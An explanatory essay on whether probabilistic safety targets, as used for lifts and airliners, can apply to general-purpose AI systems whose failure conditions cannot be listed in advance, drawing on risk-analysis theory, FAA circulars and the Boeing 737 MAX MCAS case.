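# Whether probabilistic safety targets can apply to AI systems whose failures cannot be listed in advance

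## How a probabilistic safety target depends on a list of failure conditions

A probabilistic safety target is the highest probability that a regulator or manufacturer allows for a dangerous failure of a machine. The best-known example is the limit for airliners of roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and designers of reactors, chemical plants and lifts work to similar limits. Regulators now want something comparable for general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, including tasks their developers did not specify. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced of these systems already calls for estimates of systemic risk but leaves the method open. The main obstacle, they say, is that nobody knows how to specify beforehand how advanced AI might fail,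 as engineers can for nuclear and aerospace systems. Whether this makes probabilistic targets impossible to apply to AI, or only harder to apply, depends on how the calculation uses the list of failures.

### Failure, severity and target in a lift

An ordinary lift has few parts. According to *Lifts in the New Millennium*, a paper in the trade magazine *Elevator World*, the design long ago settled into a more or less fixed set: car, ropes, motor, counterweight, buffer and safety devices. This makes the dangers easy to name. The car may go too fast, it may travel with its doors open, or the ropes may go slack. Each of these is a failure condition, a named state, caused by failures or errors, that affects the safety of the system or of people. One condition can have many causes. For example, a worn brake, a faulty motor controller or a badly matched counterweight can each make the car go too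 fast.

Assessors next give each failure condition a severity class, a grade of harm such as minor or catastrophic, before they look at its probability. For example, a lift car stopping a few centimetres above the landing might be classed as minor because it may trip somebody, and a car falling down the shaft as catastrophic because it may kill everyone inside.

The more severe the harm from a failure, the lower the probability allowed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A*, a 1988 circular that the agency has since replaced, describes an "inverse relationship between the probability and the severity of each failure condition". European rules for one category of vertical take-off aircraft range from one in a thousand for a minor failure to one in a billion for a catastrophic one, according to a summary by the International Federation of Airworthiness. For lifts, the target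 applies to the device that guards against a named danger. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) uses "safety integrity levels" to set the target for each electronic safety function. At level 3, a function that guards the lift continuously must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

The theory behind this practice has a standard statement. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The risk is then the whole set:

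{(s1, p1, x1), (s2, p2, x2), ..., (sN, pN, xN)}

For a lift, one triplet might be "car travels with doors open; one chance in ten million per year; one passenger killed". Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same value. In practice, severity classes preserve this distinction by setting separate limits for deaths and minor injuries.

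This definition makes the scenarios part of the risk, so two analysts who list different scenarios for the same lift have, strictly speaking, described two different risks. Twenty years later, Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) conceded in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* that different methods of finding scenarios produce different sets. They thought this was harmless in practice but awkward in theory, so they amended the definition to treat any actual list as an approximation of a "true" set that belongs to the problem itself.

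The obvious objection is that the true set of failure scenarios is endless. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents published in 1975, said they were worried about the scenarios missing from its list rather than those on it. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and suggested adding an "other" category with its own probability. They also replied that any alternative to building reactors has an incomplete list too, so incompleteness cannot by itself decide between the options. This second reply is fair when the options' unknowns are of similar size, but it doesn't help with a safety target, because a target is a fixed number and not a comparison between options with incomplete lists.

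### The unlisted remainder

The dependence on the list is easiest to see in a sum. Take a single severity class, say failures that kill, and let R stand from here on for one number: the probability that a particular lift kills somebody through a failure in a given year. The assessors have listed N failure conditions in this class, with probabilities p1 to pN. If the conditions are rare and separate, their probabilities add:

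R = p1 + p2 + ... + pN + r

The last term, r, is the unlisted remainder: the probability of serious harm from conditions that are not on the list. (Where listed conditions overlap, adding them counts some events twice and overstates the total, which is an error in the safe direction.)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the target T is one in a million per year and the list has ten conditions, each with a probability of five in a hundred million. The listed conditions then add up to five in ten million, which is half the target. The lift meets the target only if r, the probability of failure from unlisted conditions, is below the other half. If r is one in a hundred thousand, the total is about ten times the target, even though the listed conditions add up to less than the target, and better brakes would hardly change the total.

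Since r cannot be negative, the total for the listed conditions is a minimum for R. If that total exceeds T, an assessor can conclude that the lift misses the target. To show that the lift meets the target, the assessor also needs an upper limit on r, which must come from an argument outside the list.

There are three such arguments for a lift. First, it has few functions. It must hold the car, move it, stop it and keep the doors shut between floors. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2012) describes a method in which the analyst lists everything that must happen for the system to succeed, then treats the failure of each item as a set of scenarios. Together these sets are complete. Second, a lift's physical effects are limited. A car in a shaft can crush, drop, trap or electrocute people in or near it, but it cannot harm people far away,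 so even an unforeseen failure can do only limited harm. Third, lifts have a service history. If a large number of lift-years pass without a fatal failure of an unlisted kind, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below about three divided by that number. Three million lift-years without such a failure would support a limit of one in a million per year, for lifts like those in the record.

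### The argument about general-purpose AI

The case against using such targets for AI takes these observations and adds one about AI:

1. Probabilistic safety targets apply to failure conditions that somebody has named and graded by severity.
2. A claim that a whole system meets a target also needs an upper bound on r.
3. In ordinary engineering that bound rests on a finite set of functions, limited physical effects and service history.
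4. A general-purpose AI system lacks these.

The first premise largely describes existing practice. In the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), for example, deductive analysis starts from a particular postulated failure condition and works back to its causes. The second premise is arithmetic. The third fits the lift well, but it is a claim about engineering in general and may give the older industries too much credit. If regulators have accepted aeroplanes or reactors without a real bound on r, then the lack of one sets an AI system apart less than the argument suggests.

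The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which Jackson and colleagues support directly. Probabilistic risk assessment, the calculation of total risk from listed accident sequences and their probabilities, assumes that analysts can identify most failures in advance, whereas the open-ended abilities of AI systems produce "difficult-to-enumerate failure modes". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats how to account for unknown risks and complex interactions that existing techniques capture poorly as an unsolved question. Both works report a difficulty but do not prove that no bound exists. "Lacks" is probably too strong in any case. A chatbot without access to other software has fairly limited effects, and a widely used one soon builds up a service history, though that history becomes less applicable with each new model.

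If the premises hold, two different conclusions might follow. The weaker one is that nobody can show that a general-purpose AI system meets a target. On this view, R has a definite size, but the evidence is too thin to establish it. More testing, more incident reports or tighter limits on use would help, so AI falls short of aircraft only in degree. The stronger conclusion is that the target has no definite meaning for such a system, because there is no definite set of failure conditions whose probabilities could be added up. More evidence would not help in that case, because there would be no number to estimate, and AI would differ from aircraft in kind.

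Kaplan and Garrick's original definition supports the stronger conclusion: if the scenarios are part of the risk, then without a determinate set of scenarios there is no determinate risk. The 2001 amendment counts against it, since a poor list can still approximate a true set. But a problem must be definite to have a true set of scenarios. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) treats every risk scenario as a departure from the scenario in which all goes as planned, and says that an analyst's first job is to write that scenario down very clearly. For a lift, this takes one sentence: the car goes to the floor requested and opens its doors level with the landing. For a system that takes on tasks its developer never specified, it is hard to see what the developer would write. A working method for breaking into a computer network is a success if a security tester asked for it, but a failure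 if a thief did. If success depends on the user and the purpose, then the set of departures from it depends on them too.

### Level of description

One way round this is to describe failures more broadly. "The system contributes to more than fifty deaths" has a fairly definite meaning whatever the user had asked for, and California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of that kind. A lift can also go wrong in endlessly many ways if they are described in enough detail. So the variety of things an AI system might do is not enough to show that probabilistic safety targets cannot apply to it.

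A failure condition's level of description is how coarsely an analyst states it. At the coarse end, a list for a lift could be complete with one line, "the lift harms somebody", but it would be nearly useless for working out a probability, except by counting injuries on similar lifts. At the fine end, a line might read "grit from building work on the fourth floor wears the rope of the speed governor, which slips when the car is full". An engineer can try to estimate the chance of each step in that chain, but no list of such chains will ever be complete. The lists analysts use in practice lie in between. Kaplan and Garrick observed that the "scenarios" in a risk analysis are really categories, with "pipe break" covering breaks of every size and kind.

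A coarse list that looks complete can therefore hide its omissions inside the listed probabilities. Elevator World gives the example of a safety function that has to detect a danger, process the signal and act on it. Engineers calculate its probability of failure from the failure rates of the components that do this. If a designer makes the function so slow that the accident always happens before the device responds, the calculated probability of failure may be very low even though the function fails every time it is needed. The list included "Protection against overspeed fails", but the calculation left out development errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation rather than broken parts. In terms of the sum, r was small but one of the p's was badly wrong. The same could happen with a short list of AI catastrophes, which could be complete even if nobody has a sound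 way to estimate the probabilities of its entries.

The level of description also affects attempts to measure r without a list. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt a statistical problem that also arises in ecology, estimating the chance that the next animal seen will belong to a species not yet recorded. The tester runs an AI system on tasks drawn from those it will meet in use and notes whether each session produces a new kind of failure. After every session, an algorithm gives an upper bound on the chance that the next one will produce another new kind, and the tester may stop once the bound is low enough. The researchers tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. Drawing from these sessions at random, they needed 3,045 on average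 to bring the bound below 10% at 95% confidence.

This bound on unseen failures needs no finite set of functions, so it counts against the unqualified form of premise 4. It is still far from a safety target. The 10% covers new failures of any severity, and by the rule used above for lifts, showing a limit of one in a million would take about three million sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. The test tasks must also match those met in use, or differ from them in a known way. The size of r also depends partly on how finely someone has chosen to divide up failures. Li and colleagues note that a very coarse taxonomy may let the tester stop sooner, which would not make the AI system any safer.

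### Four questions for any technology

To find out how much a technology's safety case owes to its list, one can ask:

- What generates the list?
- Who assigns severity, and on what knowledge?
- What bounds the remainder?
- What do people do where listing fails?

For lifts, a team draws up the list of failure conditions. ISO's *Lifts (elevators), escalators and moving walks* (2009) recommends members with varied experience, for example in installing, inspecting and servicing lifts, and supplies tables of hazards, causes and effects for quick reference. It warns that one person alone might produce a less comprehensive assessment. The team also judges severity from what its members know of past incidents and accidents, and ISO acknowledges that the process has "a certain degree of subjectivity". The fixed design, confined setting and long record of lifts put a bound on the failures left off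 the list.

Engineers know all the ways a simple device can fail, but not all the ways the processors in a modern lift's electronics can. Elevator World's *Why PESSRAL Is Not PESS*, on programmable safety electronics in lifts, explains that the general standard sets stricter requirements for components whose failures are not all known, and that the European lift standard requires two channels at safety integrity level 3. Designers do not need a complete list of processor faults, because a second channel can catch an unlisted fault in the first, provided that the same fault does not affect both at once.

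## Transport aeroplanes and the assumed list of one hundred catastrophic failures

An airliner has many more functions than a lift, and it cannot simply stop where it is when a fault occurs. Its manufacturer still has to show that each catastrophic failure condition has a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, describes the usual way to show this, though a manufacturer may use a different method if the FAA accepts it. The circular covers systems and equipment, such as flight controls, displays and hydraulics. Other rules govern structural strength and handling.

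### From functions to allowed probabilities

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment (FHA), in which engineers systematically identify the failure conditions of each function of a system and give each condition a severity class. They list what the aeroplane and its systems have to do, such as slow down on the runway or show the pilots their height. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and anything else that could make the effects worse.

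Engineers identify failure conditions at more than one level. Some conditions apply to the aeroplane as a whole, whatever its design. For example, "loss of all braking" is a failure condition whether the brakes are hydraulic or electric. Engineers find others only by examining how a particular system works. Some equipment, such as a pressurised bottle, is dangerous in itself. Engineers must also consider combinations, because failures that are each minor can be catastrophic together.

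The list is based on functions rather than parts, so a complicated machine can have a short list. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but its only possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and no prediction.

The engineers then grade each failure condition by its effects on the aeroplane, the crew and everyone else. They may choose a milder class if another system can do the same job, or if the pilots would notice the problem in time to deal with it. The class fixes the allowed probability:

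| Severity class | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
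| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

The limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions are approximate. The FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit, because data on how often components fail are seldom precise. The probability is an average over the fleet. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur in the life of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly.

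### One function worked through

The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), a similar circular for small aeroplanes, includes a sample FHA for the display of attitude. Attitude is the angle of the aeroplane to the horizon, nose up or down and wings level or banked. A pilot in cloud cannot see the horizon and depends on the display to keep control. The sample gives this one function four failure conditions:

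| Failure condition | Effect | Class | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main display fails but a standby works | The crew use the standby and have more to do | Major | Qualitative, perhaps with a fault tree |
| All attitude information fails | The crew may lose control in cloud | Catastrophic | Qualitative, and a fault tree with numbers |
| One display is wrong and the crew can tell | The crew disregard it | Major | Qualitative, perhaps with a fault tree |
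| The information is wrong and the crew cannot tell | The crew follow it and may lose control | Catastrophic | Qualitative, and a fault tree with numbers |

The same faulty sensor could produce either of the last two conditions, depending on whether the pilots realise that the display is wrong. If there is any doubt, the FAA wants the engineers to assume that the pilots won't realise.

A longer list in the same circular grades dozens of other functions in this way. Losing all display of altitude is hazardous, but displaying a wrong altitude without a warning is catastrophic, presumably because a pilot with no reading knows it is missing. Losing the oil pressure gauge is only minor, since the pilot can watch the oil temperature instead. The FAA presents the list as a guide, not a checklist, and says that aeroplanes differ too much in equipment and handling for a single FHA to serve them all.

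### Checking a condition against its limit

For a catastrophic failure condition, engineers usually draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the condition and works down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a small aeroplane has two independent attitude displays, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. Multiplying the two gives a one in 100 million chance that both fail on the same flight. This is well within the limit of one in a million for the smallest aeroplanes, but ten times too high for an airliner. With a third display, the chance of all three failing would be one in a trillion.

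The multiplication is valid only if the displays fail independently. If all three share one power supply that fails once in ten million hours, the chance of losing all three in a given hour is about one in ten million, and the third display makes almost no difference. So engineers also check whether one piece of equipment could damage other equipment nearby, whether an outside event such as a bird strike or burst tyre could disable several systems at once, and whether a single design or maintenance mistake could affect all the backups. According to the FAA, these checks can also reveal failures that nobody had foreseen, so the list may grow while engineers work on it.

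However, engineers assign probabilities only after they have identified and graded the failure conditions. The FAA describes this earlier work as "necessarily qualitative" and relies on experienced engineering judgement to make sure that the list is complete. An applicant has to describe how the analysis was shown to be complete. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the probabilities of the listed conditions (the p's in the lift example), but nobody has to estimate r, the probability of the conditions that the engineers missed.

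### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic conditions goes back to the supersonic airliner Concorde. In an appendix on the history, the FAA traces it to the British Civil Aviation Authority, whose reasoning went as follows:

1. In the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly a tenth of them resulted from the aeroplane's systems, which is one in ten million hours.
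3. The catastrophic failures of a new aeroplane's systems should together be no more frequent than that.
4. If an aeroplane has at most one hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each may have a hundredth of the total, which is one in a billion.

The British authority based the opening figure on accident records and the tenth on a rough estimate. The figure of one hundred had less support than either. In *System Design and Analysis*, an older European counterpart of the American circular, the Joint Aviation Authorities wrote that the number is "assumed, arbitrarily". They explained that with only a limit on the total, nobody could tell whether an aeroplane met it until somebody had analysed all its systems together. Assuming a number gives each condition a fixed share of the limit, so the team working on the brakes can show compliance without waiting for the team working on the displays.

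The original Concorde standard limited only the total probability of catastrophic failure. It set no numerical limit for individual catastrophic conditions, on the principle that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure was. The general British requirements later added a limit of one in a billion for each condition, and the FAA adopted it in 1982.

The arithmetic is simple. If B is the total allowed for all catastrophic conditions and N is the number of conditions, then each may have a probability of

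p = B / N

With B at one in ten million and N at 100, p is one in a billion. If an aeroplane instead had 1,000 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at that limit, their combined probability would be one in a million per flight hour. That is ten times the budget and equal to the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British authority started with. To stay within the budget, each condition would need a limit of one in ten billion. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore depends on a guess about how many catastrophic conditions an aeroplane has.

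For single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds, the FAA assumed about ten catastrophic conditions, based on past service, instead of a hundred. It started from one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility and again put a tenth of these down to systems. Dividing that tenth among ten conditions gave a limit of one in a million per hour for each. If the FAA had assumed a hundred conditions, the limit would have been ten times stricter with no change in the accident record. The FAA adds that an aeroplane with considerably more than ten such conditions may need a lower limit.

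Cost also influenced these limits. Many small aeroplanes could not have had modern electronic displays if the displays had to meet airliner standards, and the FAA cites evidence from a trial in Alaska that the looser limits brought a significant safety benefit. A pilot with a fairly reliable display is safer than one with no display. This is a sensible way to choose a limit, but it makes the limit partly a matter of policy.

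The length of the list also depends on how finely engineers divide the conditions. An engineer could count "loss of all attitude information" as one condition, or as separate conditions for take-off, cruise and landing, which would give it three allowances of one in a billion instead of one. The FAA limits this problem by requiring the calculation for each condition to include every combination of failures that contributes to it, so listing causes separately doesn't add allowances. Defining conditions by function also helps. Even so, one in a billion per condition is a consistent standard only if engineers divide conditions in roughly the same way.

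The limit for a single catastrophic condition can give a false impression of the combined risk. The FAA says such a condition should be so improbable that nobody expects it in the entire life of an aeroplane type. If a hypothetical type flew 50 million hours in total, one condition at the limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours would be expected to occur 0.05 times, which fits that description. A hundred conditions at the limit would be expected to occur five times between them. A long list does not prove that an aeroplane is dangerous, though, because many of the conditions on it may be far below their limits.

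The British authority divided the whole budget among the hundred conditions, leaving nothing for r. An aeroplane with only sixty listed conditions has forty unused shares, which might cover some unlisted ones, but nobody chose the number one hundred for that purpose. The 2024 circular calls for a final assessment of the aeroplane as a whole but sets no numerical limit on the sum.

The FAA says that the numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and that they apply only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. It has left them unchanged since Concorde because the safety that aeroplanes achieve in service, under the whole set of rules, has remained acceptable. That service record matters more here than anything in the derivation, because it includes failures that nobody listed. A large fleet can fly enough hours to show whether catastrophic failures of all kinds happen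 more than once in ten million hours, but confirming a rate of one in a billion hours for a single condition by flying is much harder.

### Equipment for which nobody could define the scenarios

The FAA exempts some equipment from the probability rule because it could not find a workable way to apply the rule. Escape slides and emergency lighting are the clearest examples. The severity of a slide failure depends on why people are leaving the aeroplane, how many exits are usable, where any fire is and other factors. The FAA says that the probability of these situations "cannot be determined", and that it has not been able to define scenarios in which a manufacturer could show compliance. Instead it requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

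Brakes are partly exempt from the ordinary probability rule. A single failure in the brake system could happen on a long dry runway or a short wet one, and the FAA considers the circumstances too varied for any structured estimate of how often it would occur or how it would end. A separate rule instead forbids any single brake-system failure from more than doubling the distance the aeroplane needs to stop under braking. Once a design meets that rule, the FAA sees no need to analyse the circumstances one by one. The exemption is narrow, and the ordinary rule still applies to a broken hydraulic line that also stops the spoilers from deploying on the ground.

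These exemptions are evidence that aviation regulators do not insist on a number for everything. When they could not list the scenarios, they used a design requirement and, for brakes, a limit on how bad the result could be. However, the FAA could do this only because it knew what the equipment was for. A slide has to get people to the ground and a brake has to stop the aeroplane, and an engineer can test both without knowing which emergency they will be used in. The exemptions also cover only a few items, and most of the aeroplane's other systems have to pass the full assessment.

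The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often crews will make errors. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload the crew, engineers may assume that the crew will respond correctly, an assumption that failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. The fault tree then gives a wrong response a probability of zero, so a very small calculated probability can depend on an unquantified judgement about people.

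### Failures that engineers must assume will happen

The oldest protection against unlisted failures is the fail-safe rule, which predates the probability targets. Designers must assume that any single component or connection will fail during a flight, and must ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. The rule applies even if the manufacturer calculates that a part will fail only once in a trillion hours.

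The rule reduces the need for a complete list of causes. Engineers only have to show that the aeroplane can land without a pump, whether the pump stops because of metal fatigue, a bad weld or something nobody has thought of. The FAA counts any set of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Fail-safe design also includes safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions", which address r about as directly as a designer can.

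A design can pass the numerical test and still break these rules. The FAA gives the example of an unnamed system in which seven combinations of faults could cause the same catastrophe. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight of two and a half hours, or roughly 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the limit. The design still does not comply, because one of the faults can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours and so has a four in a thousand chance of already being present on a given flight, when the FAA allows one in a thousand. If that fault is present, a single further failure is enough to cause the catastrophe, and the rule is meant to keep that situation rare whatever the total probability.

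Fail-safe design gives strong protection, but it too relies on judgement. Engineers still need to know what a failed part will do, and the FAA warns that an analysis working up from the components usually identifies only the dominant ways of failing. Engineers can easily plan for a pump that stops, but not for an intermittent short circuit that the monitor meant to detect it happens to miss. The design also cannot survive some single failures. Engineers may set one aside if any knowledgeable person would conclude that it simply would not occur, and the FAA forbids using probabilities to reach that conclusion. Other rules cover engine parts that burst through their casing.

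### Mistakes in the design

A backup protects against a part that breaks, but not against a development error that it shares. Three attitude displays running the same faulty program can all show the same wrong angle at once.

Engineers used to find such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. For a complex system this is impractical, because it would take too many tests, or impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system might be in. There is also no sound way to assign a probability to the mistakes that remain. *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 1988), the version that the 2024 circular replaced, explains that it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors left after testing. The FAA therefore faced a small version of the problem of unlisted failures decades ago, with ordinary programs that engineers wrote by hand.

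Regulators address these errors through development assurance, planned activities meant to give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected them. Engineers have to state what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be. In its circular for small aeroplanes, the FAA grades this rigour by letter. A main system whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A in a commuter aeroplane but only level C in the smallest class.

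These letters describe how carefully people worked on the software. Because the FAA prints them beside the probabilities in a single table, a reader could take level A to mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, but the FAA doesn't claim this in either circular. When engineers put software into a fault tree, the calculated result covers the hardware that runs it but not the chance that the program is wrong. A failure condition can therefore be on the list and still have a badly mistaken probability, as with the slow safety function in a lift.

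### What carries over to AI

Airliners have a finite set of functions and a long service history, but regulators have never calculated a bound on r before approving a new type. They rely on a careful list of failures, the fail-safe rule, development assurance and the record of earlier aeroplanes built in the same way. The argument against probabilistic targets for AI is therefore only partly right about airliners when it assumes that ordinary engineering has such a bound. To put AI in a different category, the sceptic has to show both that its list of failures is incomplete and that AI developers have nothing to use in place of the other protections.

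Development assurance is the most relevant of them, because AI misbehaviour is more like a development error than a broken part. When a chatbot gives somebody dangerous instructions, the computers running it are usually working correctly, and the cause is how the developer trained the model or what the developer asked it to do. Such a fault has no rate of wear to put into a fault tree, and a second copy of the model is no backup because it has the same weaknesses. An aviation engineer following the FAA's practice would not assign this kind of fault a probability. Requiring an AI developer to show a one-in-a-billion chance of misbehaviour is therefore stricter than anything aviation regulators ask of software.

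The 2024 circular contains no guidance on machine learning, but its general approach would suit some learned systems better than others. The FHA for a neural network with one narrow job, such as recognising a runway, would look much like the one for the windshear system. The network may miss the runway, report one that isn't there or put it in the wrong place. Development assurance would be harder, because the network's behaviour comes from training data and not from code that engineers wrote to meet stated requirements.

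Both stages are difficult for a general-purpose AI system. Development assurance needs complete and correct requirements, but nobody can write these for tasks that the developer never specified, so the requirements are incomplete for the same reason as the list of failure conditions. Severity is also hard to grade without knowing how the system will be used. Engineers can call misleading attitude information catastrophic because they know what a pilot in cloud will do with it. A misleading answer from a chatbot might make someone lose a quiz or lead a nurse to give the wrong dose, so engineers can't grade its severity until somebody specifies the use.

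The FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events that engineers must consider, and separate industry standards cover security. With AI systems, the main worry is often that someone will cause harm on purpose. A functional hazard assessment that copied the aviation rules would omit this threat even if it listed every accidental failure.

The FAA's grading of autopilots suggests how an AI developer could grade a system without a complete list of its failures. In the small-aeroplane circular, the FAA classes an autopilot malfunction as major if the autopilot has limited authority over one axis of movement, hazardous if it has limited authority over several, and catastrophic if its authority is unlimited. Engineers can assign the class without knowing which fault will occur, because it depends on how far the autopilot can move the controls. An AI developer could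 likewise restrict what a system may do without a person's approval, and grade the system with those restrictions in place. The grade would lapse if a customer removed them.

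## The Boeing 737 MAX and a severity class assigned in advance

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's engineers had listed this failure condition during the design and graded it "major", the class for failures that significantly reduce safety margins but should not bring down the aeroplane. The case therefore raises the question of whether engineers can judge how bad a failure will be before it has occurred in service.

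### What MCAS did

The MAX is a version of the older 737 with larger engines. While designing it, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was high. If this angle grows too large, the wings stall. To counter the tendency, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

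The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, it moved the stabiliser by up to a fixed amount, called its authority. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. They could also cut the electric power to the stabiliser and move it by turning a wheel by hand.

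The aeroplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read far too high, MCAS would push the nose down even if the aeroplane was flying normally.

### The conditions Boeing listed

Boeing's functional hazard assessment covered both the loss of MCAS and its unwanted activation:

| Failure condition | Class | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS does not work | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
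| MCAS activates when it should not, in normal flight | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| MCAS activates when it should not, in a rarer range of flight conditions | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |

The major class included unwanted activation to the full authority, which is what happened in the accidents.

The hazardous class was less demanding than it looks. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined Boeing's calculation in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing had multiplied the probability of the failure by a one in 1,000 chance that the aeroplane would be in the rarer flight conditions at the time. A fault with a probability of one in 10,000 could therefore meet a limit of one in ten million. In the team's view, the FAA meant the one in 1,000 figure for choosing flight tests, not for this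 calculation. Boeing assigned no probability to the pilots' behaviour.

### How assumptions about pilots set the class

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, which it used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
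- Pilots would immediately relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming, which means adjusting the stabiliser so that they no longer have to push or pull.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions agreed with FAA rules and guidance. Flight test guidance often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which a pilot should easily overcome.

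The team found no studies to support those times. The three-second figure dated back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Working airline pilots in a NASA study had responded much more slowly, even to events they expected. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming. A manufacturer had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

Boeing checked the severity class with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor because, it told the NTSB, it was testing the response to an unwanted activation whatever the cause. The pilots therefore never had to deal with the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off.

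A list of failure conditions is easier to keep complete if it leaves out causes. But the severity of the unwanted activation depended on its cause, because the cause determined what else was happening in the cockpit. Boeing's description of the condition covered every cause but was too broad to grade its severity.

### What the class allowed

A failure condition classed as major requires less analysis than one classed as hazardous or catastrophic. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) found that this classification did not require Boeing to draw a fault tree or examine the effects of each component's failure, according to a passage of its report quoted by the aviation site AirInsight.

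The class also allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) estimates that angle-of-attack sensors on the MAX had failed about once in a million hours by the time of the first crash. That rate is ten times the limit for a hazardous condition but well within the limit for a major one. The estimate is very rough because it rests on a single failure. A longer record for all 737s contains 25 false or genuine stall warnings, mostly due to these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in ten million. Neither figure is evidence that Boeing badly misjudged the sensor's reliability.

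If Boeing had graded the condition catastrophic, the fail-safe rule would have forbidden relying on a single sensor, however reliable. But engineers can apply that rule only to failures they recognise as catastrophic, so Boeing also lost this protection when it graded the condition too low.

### A larger authority

MCAS was originally meant for high speeds and could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aeroplane also needed help near a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser had to move further to have enough effect. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down in total, so two uncorrected activations would now take it to its limit.

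At 0.27 degrees per second, a movement of 0.6 degrees ends by itself in just over two seconds, before a pilot is assumed to respond. A movement of 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds. At low speed, the design now depended on the pilots responding promptly to keep an unwanted movement small.

Boeing had pilots assess the change in a simulator and kept the severity class the same. Boeing told the NTSB that these assessments had included activation to the maximum authority, but AirlineRatings, summarising the Indonesian findings, reported that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated activations. Boeing reasoned that several activations were no worse than one because the crew would re-trim after each.

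Boeing did not update the main safety assessment as the design changed, because it had judged high speed to be the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the version that contained only high-speed values. A separate analysis of sensor failures covered only the worst combination, with one sensor lost and the other giving wrong readings. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS and never examined what wrong readings from one sensor alone could now do.

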